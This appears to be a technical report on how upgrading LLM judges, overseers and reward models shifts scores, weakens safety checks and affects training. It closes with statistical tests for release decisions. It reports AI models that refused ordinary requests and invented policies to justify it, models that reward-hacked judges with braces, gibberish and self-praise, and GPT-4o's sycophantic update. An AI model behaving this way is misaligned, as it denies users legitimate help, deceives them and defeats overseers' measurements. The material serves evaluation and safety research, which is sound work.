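Mistral's replacement was a resolution change, in which the scores no longer distinguish between cases. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a developer had used it to select the top 30%, most of the choices would have depended on the tie-breaking rule. The switch changed 59% of the old selection, not much less than the roughly 70% that choosing at random would change on average.

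Nothing in the announcement suggested such a problem. In release notes reproduced on the model-hosting site Ollama, Mistral calls version 3.2 a minor update that improves instruction following and tool calls and reduces repetition errors. The company expected it to match or slightly improve on version 3.1 in all other categories. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source Small model from 3.1 to 3.2* (2025), the architecture stayed the same and the model's score on Arena Hard, a public benchmark, rose from 19.6% to 43.1%.

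The new version still seemed to understand the proposals, since its explanations were specific to each one and shared very few phrases. In a separate test, Zhang and Yang asked both versions to list defects without giving a score. The new version found more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, while the old version found slightly fewer. The fault therefore lay in how the new version turned its assessment into a number. Someone who spot-checked its explanations would probably have missed this, but a simple tally of the scores would have revealed it immediately.

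The prompt's wording was part of the cause. On 48 of the proposals, rewording the rubric without changing its meaning reduced the share with the most common score from 90% to 65% and raised separation from 0.24 to 0.92. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, did not help. Even with the new wording, the newer version's scores were much less spread out than the older version's. A prompt that worked well with one version may therefore need testing and rewriting for the next.

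The collapse also did not extend to code review. The researchers gave the same models 48 short Python programs, half with a deliberately inserted bug. Mistral's average score rose from 5.0 to 6.8 (0.79 SD more lenient), but its most common score made up only 31% of all its scores. Separation fell only slightly, from 1.66 to 1.50. Qwen, which had become clearly more lenient on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A developer therefore has to test a new version on the kind of material it will judge.

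### How much would have changed without a new version

Some scores would have changed even if the same version had scored the proposals again. To measure this noise floor, Zhang and Yang had each version score them a second time. They then calculated how much of the turnover in the top 30% was due to the new version:

excess turnover = turnover between versions − average turnover when each version rescores

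| Model | Old version rescored | New version rescored | Old against new | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24% | 29% | 38% | 12 points |
| Gemma | 24% | 11% | 52% | 35 points |
| Mistral | 38% | 3% | 34% | 14 points |

About two thirds of Qwen's turnover would therefore have happened without a new version. For Gemma, the share was only about a third.

The totals for Gemma and Mistral in this analysis differ from the 39% and 59% in the main results. Mistral's figures are especially fragile because when many proposals have the same score, the choice of tie-breaking rule can greatly affect which ones make the top 30%. The new version's 3% turnover on rescoring does not mean that it judged consistently, because a fixed rule breaks the same ties in the same way each time. The old version was so noisy that rescoring replaced 38% of its selection, more than the 34% that changed between versions.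 Turnover is therefore poor evidence of Mistral's collapse, and the 93% of identical scores and the loss of separation are much stronger evidence.

Rank correlations give a clearer result. For all three models, rankings from the old and new versions correlated less with each other than either version's rankings did across two runs. With Qwen, the correlation was 0.61 between versions and at least 0.68 within each version. The new version changed the ranking for all three models, but a developer who scores each case only once will overestimate the change.

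### Giving both versions the same facts

A new version might score differently because it knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma by giving the old and new versions the same list of facts about each proposal, such as its method and datasets. If missing knowledge of this kind caused the gap in scores, the gap should have shrunk.

The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. The researchers also tried placebo lists, which contained general facts about the research area but nothing about the proposal itself. These reduced the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so the small effect of the real lists probably came from the format of the prompt, not from the information.

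This rules out only one kind of missing knowledge. The researchers deliberately kept criticism out of the lists, which covered about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Lists of actual defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not for Mistral when the researchers repeated the test. They did not try evidence prepared by experts.

Another AI model compared the reasons the old and new versions gave for each proposal whose score had moved by at least one point. In 46% of Qwen's cases, the two versions made the same assessment but gave it a different score. The share was 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, so in most of their cases the new version had made a different assessment. These shares are rough because one model did all the comparisons and no person checked them.

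A new version may also respond differently to misleading input. When the researchers attached criticisms of an unrelated proposal to a sound one, the old version of Qwen lowered the sound proposal's score by 0.95 points and the new version lowered it by 0.30. The new version was less swayed by irrelevant criticism, an improvement that comparing ordinary scores would not reveal.

### Larger and newer judges with similar accuracy

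Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They compared Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The judges chose the better of two answers on three test sets and graded single answers on the fourth. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models with the most accurate judge on each set. That judge could also come from two other model families.

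| Test set | Cases | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The researchers compared each model with the next larger one in its family, which gave 18 tests on the paired answers. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3%, no better than guessing, to 61.7%. Further increases in size had smaller and less consistent effects.

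None of the MiniMax releases was reliably more accurate than the one before. Adjacent releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, or about nine verdicts on LLMBar. The tests could easily have missed a real difference of that size, so the releases may not be equally good. Individual verdicts may also have changed between releases, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

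More accurate judges generally had less position bias. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax releases' verdicts. The 14.7% was for M2.7, the newest release and the most accurate judge on PandaLM. The difference between the MiniMax releases is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a new release will be less biased than the old one.

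### Five version changes in essay scoring

A third study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), compared judges' scores with human scores. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times. The judges included both the old and new model for five version changes.

The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the human average, along with two measures of agreement with the human scores. Correlation reflects whether the judge gives higher scores to the essays that people scored higher, while weighted kappa also depends on how far the judge's scores are from the human scores.

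| Version change | Distance from human average | Shift | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
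| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts, which ranged from 2% to 13% of the scale, were too large to be chance. For comparison, two trained people who scored the same English essays in another part of the study differed by about 1% of the scale on average.

The judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, so the shifts might differ for judges that reason before answering. All the models ran on one hosting service, Amazon Bedrock. Sunkavalli could not separate the effects of new weights from those of new serving software.

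### When agreement with people reveals the change

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that version changes would be silent, meaning that average scores would shift while weighted kappa stayed within 0.02 of its old value. None of the five changes met this condition, and in four of them weighted kappa moved by more than chance would explain. Agreement statistics can therefore reveal that a judge has changed, which is evidence that such damage is not always silent.

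The reason lies in how weighted kappa treats an offset between the judge and the human. It is defined as:

weighted kappa = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same essay. E is the same average after pairing the judge's scores with human scores at random. Expanding the squares gives:

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (judge's variance + human variance + offset²)

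The offset is the difference between the two average scores, and the covariance measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. Suppose the judge's scores and the human scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each have a standard deviation of 180 points, which is about right for the human scores in this study. A judge that averages 56 points below people, as Sonnet 4.5 did, then has a weighted kappa of 0.48, and one that averages 189 points below, as Sonnet 4.6 did, has 0.32. The measured kappas were lower, partly because the study calculated kappa separately for each of five criteria, but they fell by a similar proportion, from 0.36 to 0.25. The correlation, which the offset doesn't affect, rose slightly.

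Weighted kappa can still miss a large shift. Llama's scores dropped by 71 points, from about 30 above the human average to about 40 below it. Its distance from the human scores hardly changed, so its weighted kappa was 0.38 both times. The change for Opus was statistically detectable but only about 0.01, which few developers would notice.

Whether a developer notices a change therefore depends on what they measure. Correlation was flat or higher after every change, including the one that lowered scores by 133 points, so all five upgrades would have looked harmless or slightly beneficial to a developer who tracked only correlation. Weighted kappa would have clearly revealed the problem with Sonnet 4.6. It would probably also have revealed Mistral's collapse on the research proposals, because scores that hardly vary have almost no covariance with anything. But weighted kappa requires human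 scores on the same scale as the judge's, which developers often lack, and it doesn't show whether the judge has become too strict or too lenient.

### Are newer judges stricter?

Zhang and Yang's results for Qwen contradict what they describe as a common assumption, that newer judges are harsher. They found no consistent direction in two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 SD, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash by 0.42 SD.

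Two further studies compared an older judge with a newer one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of about 3,000 chatbot answers and summaries. The newer model was more lenient on eight of nine criteria, by up to 7% of the scale. The two models gave identical scores in 63% to 84% of cases, depending on the criterion. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about compilers, the older GPT-4.1 scored nine models 1.2 to 6.7 points out of 100 higher than GPT-5.4 Mini did.

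The table sorts all 12 replacements by the direction of the change. Some also moved between product tiers, for example from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one, so the change of version may not explain the difference.

| | New judge more lenient | New judge stricter | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | Qwen 3.6, Mistral Small 3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nova 2 Lite | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 |
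| Different tier | DeepSeek v4-pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 Mini | |

Six judges became more lenient and five became stricter, so a developer cannot predict which way a judge will shift just from knowing that it is newer. The twelve replacements involved different tasks and are not a representative sample, so there could still be a slight tendency either way. Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet went in opposite directions, so the direction of a model's last update does not reliably predict the direction of the next.

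The same replacement can also make scoring stricter on some material and more lenient on other material. Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays, but when Sunkavalli also had both versions score four sets of English essays, the newer version was more lenient on average, by about 3% of the scale. It was slightly stricter on one set and about 8% more lenient on two others. The English results are less certain, because the judges' order of strictness changed considerably when the rubric was reworded.

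A small set of chosen cases can overstate or understate how much judgments will shift in use. On the 48 proposals that Zhang and Yang used as an anchor set, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, compared with 0.73 SD on the larger pool. Gemma's difference was larger on the anchor set (0.30 SD) than on the pool (0.11 SD).

Developers can at least avoid changing the prompt and the model at the same time, since the effect of one change can hide the effect of the other. Li also kept Gemini 3.1 Pro and told it to grade more strictly, which lowered average scores by up to 23% of the scale, about three times the largest shift from changing the model.

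### Keeping the old version

A developer can postpone these problems by keeping the old judge, but a hosted model may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the study's Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Singh and colleagues found that an old judge may also become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve.

Switching to a different model family is usually even more disruptive than upgrading within one. When Zhang and Yang compared the 12 possible pairs of judges from different families, average scores differed by as much as 1.6 SD, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed. Even switching from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, the judge that agreed best with human reviewers, shifted the average score by 0.82 SD and replaced 40% of the top 30%.

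## Effects on training and on release decisions

A developer may decide to release a model only if the overseer flags few enough of its outputs. After a change to the overseer, a model can pass this test without having become any safer. In training, the model also learns to give answers that the overseer scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### How a weaker overseer lets a model pass

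Suppose a developer collects a large number of a new model's replies and measures the share q that the overseer flags. Let π be the share that really break the rules, and FPR the false positive rate. The overseer flags some of the violations and some of the harmless replies:

q = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

Say that π is 2% and that the developer releases a model only if q is at most 2%:

| Overseer | Recall | FPR | Violations flagged | Harmless replies flagged | q | Result |
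|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 1% | 1.80% | 0.98% | 2.78% | Fails |
| New | 60% | 0.5% | 1.20% | 0.49% | 1.69% | Passes |

The model is the same in both rows, but the new overseer misses four times as many violations. Its accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 98.7%, so tracking accuracy would give almost no sign of the problem. Under the same 2% limit, a model can now pass with up to 2.5% of its replies breaking the rules, compared with 1.1% under the old overseer.

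### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer who knows the overseer's error rates can solve the equation for the true violation rate:

π = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives 2% for either overseer if the developer uses that overseer's own error rates. If the developer corrects the new reading with the old error rates, the result is (1.69 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.8%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected 1.69%.

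The size of this mistake follows from the two formulas:

error in π = [π × change in recall + (1 − π) × change in FPR] / (old recall − old FPR)

In the example, the 30-point loss of recall contributes −0.60 points to the sum in brackets, and the half-point drop in the false positive rate contributes −0.49. The much smaller change contributes nearly as much because harmless replies are 49 times as common as violations. Remeasuring only recall would raise the corrected rate from about 0.8% to about 1.2%, leaving roughly two thirds of the error.

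For a safer model, correcting with the old error rates can even give a negative violation rate. This happens if 0.5% of the model's replies break the rules, because the new overseer then flags 0.8% of all its replies.

### Pass marks and false fails

Overseers that give scores cause similar problems when a developer sets a pass mark or, as in the test of research proposals, keeps the top 30%. Sunkavalli measured the effect of a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays. Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges, failed many essays that people would have passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays.

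Sunkavalli then calibrated the judge on 100 human-scored anchor essays, adding a constant to every score so that the judge's average matched the human average. False fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays as pass or fail. Adding a constant removes the average difference but not the disagreements about individual essays. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human scores, which came from websites that correct practice essays.

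Calibration more than halved total errors, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might care most about false passes. That developer would need a stricter pass mark than the one calibration produces.

Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average, although a single calibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

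### When the judge stays the same but the agent changes

Error rates also depend on what the overseer is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked three unchanged judges whether patches written by 35 configurations of a coding agent had fixed 250 software issues, and used the software's own tests to determine the correct answers.

The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of these patches, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. The rate varied by agent, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches 21 to 26 percentage points more often when they came from the stronger half of the agents than when they came from the weaker half.

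Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. The cause is unclear. Showing the judges the agent's closing message did not measurably increase their acceptance of failed patches. Some of the failed patches may have been correct, since GPT-5.5 disputed 23% of the test results in a sample of those that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for this barely weakened the link between an agent's strength and false acceptance.

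This dependence makes it risky to reuse an old calibration. Li used each of the three judges to compare 20 pairs of old and new agent versions, for 60 comparisons in total, and estimated the change in success rate in two ways. The simpler method subtracted the old version's judged success rate from the new one's. The other method corrected the new version's judged rate with error rates measured on the old version, using the formula above with "accepted" in place of "flagged". The correction made 59 of the 60 estimates less accurate and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

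Much of the added error comes from dividing by a small denominator. In the earlier example the denominator was 0.89, so the division hardly enlarged the error. Li's judges were much worse at telling working patches from failed ones, so their denominators were typically between 0.19 and 0.38. Dividing by such numbers multiplies a change in the error rates by roughly three to five, and also multiplies sampling noise. In simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the agent, correction still made the error 1.7 times as large. Noise therefore explains part of the fivefold increase, but not most of it.

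It is also unsafe to base release decisions on uncorrected verdicts. In eight comparisons, the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. In three others, the tests confirmed an improvement that the judge missed. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. These disagreements do not by themselves show that the judges' errors depend on the agent, because the simulated judges disagreed with the tests even more often.

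The most serious mistake came from a separate test of customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude. The written policy forbade agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, but the official result depended only on the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of the cases where it rejected a Claude success, and in none of those where it rejected a GPT-4o success. The judge was arguably right by the written policy, so a developer has to decide which standard counts before calibrating the judge to it.

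Rescoring a fixed anchor set cannot reveal this kind of error because the set contains none of the new agent's outputs. Li recommends checking the real outcomes of both versions on a random sample of tasks.

### Why training finds errors that benchmarks miss

A benchmark measures how an overseer judges a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers it has to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift. A reward model may predict preferences well on the answers it was trained on but fail on answers that were rare or absent in that data.

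Suppose an update makes a reward model give full marks to any answer consisting of a single opening brace. No benchmark answer looks like this, so the reward model still ranks the benchmark answers as it did before. But a model in training tries a huge number of answers, and if it happens to write only the brace, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

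Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning that it scores above the average for its group. An origin change has no effect on the advantage, because adding a point to every answer's score also adds a point to the average. If a resolution change gives every answer in a group the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Extra reward for one kind of answer is more dangerous, because training can make such answers common even if the model rarely writes them at first.

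Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, used this reasoning to predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. They calculated each flaw's exposure, the number of bad answers that the judge would reward in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

Researchers trained a small model on math problems against seven judges and looked for 14 known tricks. Twelve of the main runs ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six of them.

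The original model almost never used these tricks (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without this fine-tuning, no trick became dominant within 300 training steps. The study therefore shows which flaw a model is likely to exploit first, but not how often exploitation would occur naturally.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. A trick's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, but 0.54 if the judge also accepts five real answers.

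### A more accurate judge that ruined training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that upgrading a judge can improve its test results but make training worse. They fine-tuned a small model to check math answers against known solutions. On difficult cases, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were right from 68% to 73%.

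The researchers then used the original and fine-tuned judges to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B. With the fine-tuned judge, rewards surged after about 450 steps, but checks by GPT-4o showed that the model was getting worse. It had learned to write a single opening brace or long strings of gibberish. This did not happen with the original judge. The best average score on six math benchmarks was 57.3 with the original judge, 55.6 with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0 with a rule-based checker alone.

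Lyu and colleagues later tested the same two judges on models that already used the tricks occasionally. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%, but the fine-tuned judge accepted the single brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. If 4% of the 256 answers in a training step are braces, the exposure is 6.5 with the fine-tuned judge and 1.3 with the original. No trick with an exposure below 1.9 took over in the main runs. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

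The original judge was also vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted many of the tricks when they tested it directly, and they suspect that their model was too weak to exploit it.

### Training with one added bias

Comparing two judges leaves open which of their differences caused the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect by changing one thing. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from an ordinary judge, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 for answers that had a certain irrelevant feature. The table gives results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers:

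| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. In a second set of runs, which trained models to follow instructions, self-praise lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 33.3 to 23.7. Yet the model trained with the bonus did slightly better than the cleanly trained one on Arena-Hard (10.5, compared with 8.5), where another LLM compares answers. A benchmark that uses an LLM judge can therefore fail to show the damage if its judge also rewards the same feature.

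Six of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset led to reward hacking. The hacking began between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could look fine even if the full run would fail. It tended to begin earlier when good answers already had the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. However, the bonus was large, given that an ordinary score above 0.5 already counted as success, and a routine change to a reward model may add a much smaller bias.

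### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product involved a change in the mix of training rewards. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

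According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

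| Answer | Main reward | User-rating reward | Total, main reward only | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once the new reward, based on user ratings, has more than 44% of the weight. A resolution change in the main reward model would lower this threshold. If the gap between its scores for the two answers shrank from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 17%. A developer could therefore shift the balance between rewards by upgrading one reward model, without changing the weights.

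OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavior problems even when the metrics look good.

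This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company published no reward weights and no results from removing one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the new reward contributed to the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Checking training with a second judge

A developer can check for reward hacking by having a second judge score the model's outputs during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this with a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge is simply more lenient by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the judge used in training.

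*SeekJudge* (2026) made a similar comparison with a rule-based checker instead of a second judge. The researchers trained the same model to operate computer programs, using three different reward models. The table gives the changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Rise in pass rate, reward model | Rise in pass rate, rule-based checker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
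| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The run with CUAJudge was by far the most successful when judged by its own reward model, but it improved no more than the run with OS-Themis according to the rule-based checker.

Many tasks have no rule-based checker, and a second LLM judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled small judges from a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train chat models. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But when the researchers used the 14-billion-parameter judge to train a model, gpt-oss-120b's scores for that model eventually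 fell while the 14-billion-parameter judge's scores kept rising. The same happened with every small judge that learned to score without reasoning.

A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter student learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them and then praise its own refusal. The student seemed to work much better because the teacher also gave these responses high scores. The teacher kept doing so even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent it. GPT-4.1 also scored the responses highly as the judge on Arena-Hard, where the model got 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

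A judge does not always need to reason before scoring. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the judges that resisted tricks best gave a verdict without reasoning, and training with one of them produced no reward hacking. Those judges only had to compare a math answer with a known solution, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges scored answers to open-ended requests. A developer would have to test each new judge in a training run on the kind of task it will score, and have people read some of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the false refusals.

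## Statistical tests that a changed overseer is no worse

When a developer has run the old and new overseers on the same labelled cases, the release decision depends on whether the results rule out a loss large enough to matter. Results that show no difference between the overseers do not necessarily rule out such a loss.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

McNemar's test, published in 1947, tests for a difference between two overseers. It counts only the flips, which are the cases that exactly one overseer got right. Let b be the number that only the old overseer got right, and c the number that only the new one got right. If the change did no net harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and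 colleagues, 2026) recommends this one-sided version for detecting damage from quantization and similar changes.

Suppose the old overseer flags 180 of 200 harmful prompts and the new one flags 174. The new one misses 11 prompts that the old one flagged, and flags 5 that the old one missed. The chance of at least 11 heads in 16 tosses is 10.5%, so the loss is not significant at the usual 5% level. But the observed recall has fallen by 3 points, and its standard error, where n is the number of harmful prompts, is:

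SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n

This gives 2.0 points, so the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 6.3. The result is compatible with no loss, but also with a rise in misses from 10% to 16%.

In very large tests, by contrast, even an effect far too small to matter becomes statistically significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out about a test with more than 11,000 paired trials. Kübler and colleagues used 25,282 questions to compare Llama 3.1 8B with a version that did part of its computation in 8 bits. The loss of 0.79 points was highly significant (p = 0.00002), but the p-value does not show whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

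### Testing against a declared margin

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the new overseer is unacceptably worse. The developer first declares a margin m, the largest acceptable loss in performance. This margin is unrelated to the margin between a model's top two options. The new overseer passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below m. At a 5% significance level, this is the upper end of the two-sided 90% interval, because the test is one-sided.

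An equivalence test also rules out large gains. It requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m, which amounts to two one-sided tests. Higher recall is usually welcome, so a non-inferiority test is normally enough. An equivalence test matters when a developer compares the share of flagged outputs over time, because an overseer with better recall makes an unchanged model look worse.

With a margin of 2 points, all four combinations of results are possible:

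| 90% interval for the loss of recall | One-sided McNemar test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 6.3 points | No significant loss | Fails |
| −0.9 to 0.9 points | No significant loss | Passes |
| 0.4 to 1.6 points | Significant loss | Passes |
| 2.5 to 5.5 points | Significant loss | Fails |

The third combination occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the two languages for four models. All four differences were at most 4.8 points and passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

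### How many cases the test needs

Each case scores +1 if only the old overseer is right, −1 if only the new one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the new overseer's loss in accuracy. If the true loss is zero, the variance of one score is p_d, the share of cases where only one overseer is right, so the average over n cases has a standard error of √(p_d / n).

The new overseer passes if:

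observed loss + z₁₋α × SE < m

Here α is the accepted chance of passing an overseer whose true loss equals the margin, and z₁₋α is the matching point on the normal curve (1.645 for 5%). The developer also wants an overseer with no true loss to pass with probability 1 − β, called the power. That happens when the gap between zero and the pass mark, m − z₁₋α × SE, equals z₁₋β standard errors. Therefore:

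m = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × √(p_d / n)

Solving for n gives:

n = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × √p_d / m)²

For a recall test, suppose the old and new overseers differ in correctness on 6% of harmful cases, the margin is 2 points, α is 5% and the power is 80%. The test then needs n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √0.06 / 0.02)², which rounds up to 928 harmful cases. The overseers will differ on about 56 of these, and the new one passes if it adds at most 31 misses and corrects at least 25.

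Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 3,710. The same number is needed if the margin stays at 2 points but the new overseer truly catches 1 point less, because the true loss is then only 1 point from the margin. If the new overseer truly catches 1 point more, about 410 cases are enough.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of harmful cases the test needs. If the developer treated the two runs as separate samples, the variance would be 2 × recall × (1 − recall) instead of p_d. At 90% recall this is 0.18, three times p_d, so the test would need about 2,780 harmful cases.

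### Published requirements and a correction

Singh's toolkit, released in August 2026, applies this formula to compressed language models. It takes p_d from the atlas of 1,707 public comparisons and lists how many questions a developer needs for a margin of 2 points. The last column below adds a correction for two-sided tests, and its figures are rounded.

| Benchmark | Median p_d | Published requirement | Treated as separate samples | Corrected for two sides |
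|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 | 2,570 |

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compression switches fewer of its answers between right and wrong.

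The correction is necessary because Singh presents the figures as requirements for an equivalence test with 80% power. When the true difference is zero, an equivalence test can fail on either side. With the published figures, each side fails 20% of the time, so the power is only about 60%. To reach 80%, each side may fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing z₁₋β (0.842) with z₁₋β/₂ (1.282). This raises the overall figure from 1,855 to about 2,570. Shieh (2016) makes the same substitution in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

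The published formula is right for a one-sided non-inferiority test, so a developer who only needs to rule out a loss can use the original numbers. After the correction, detecting a difference of a given size takes fewer questions than certifying equivalence within it, which reverses one of Singh's caveats. A two-sided test for a 2-point difference needs about 2,355 questions, while certifying equivalence within 2 points needs the corrected 2,570.

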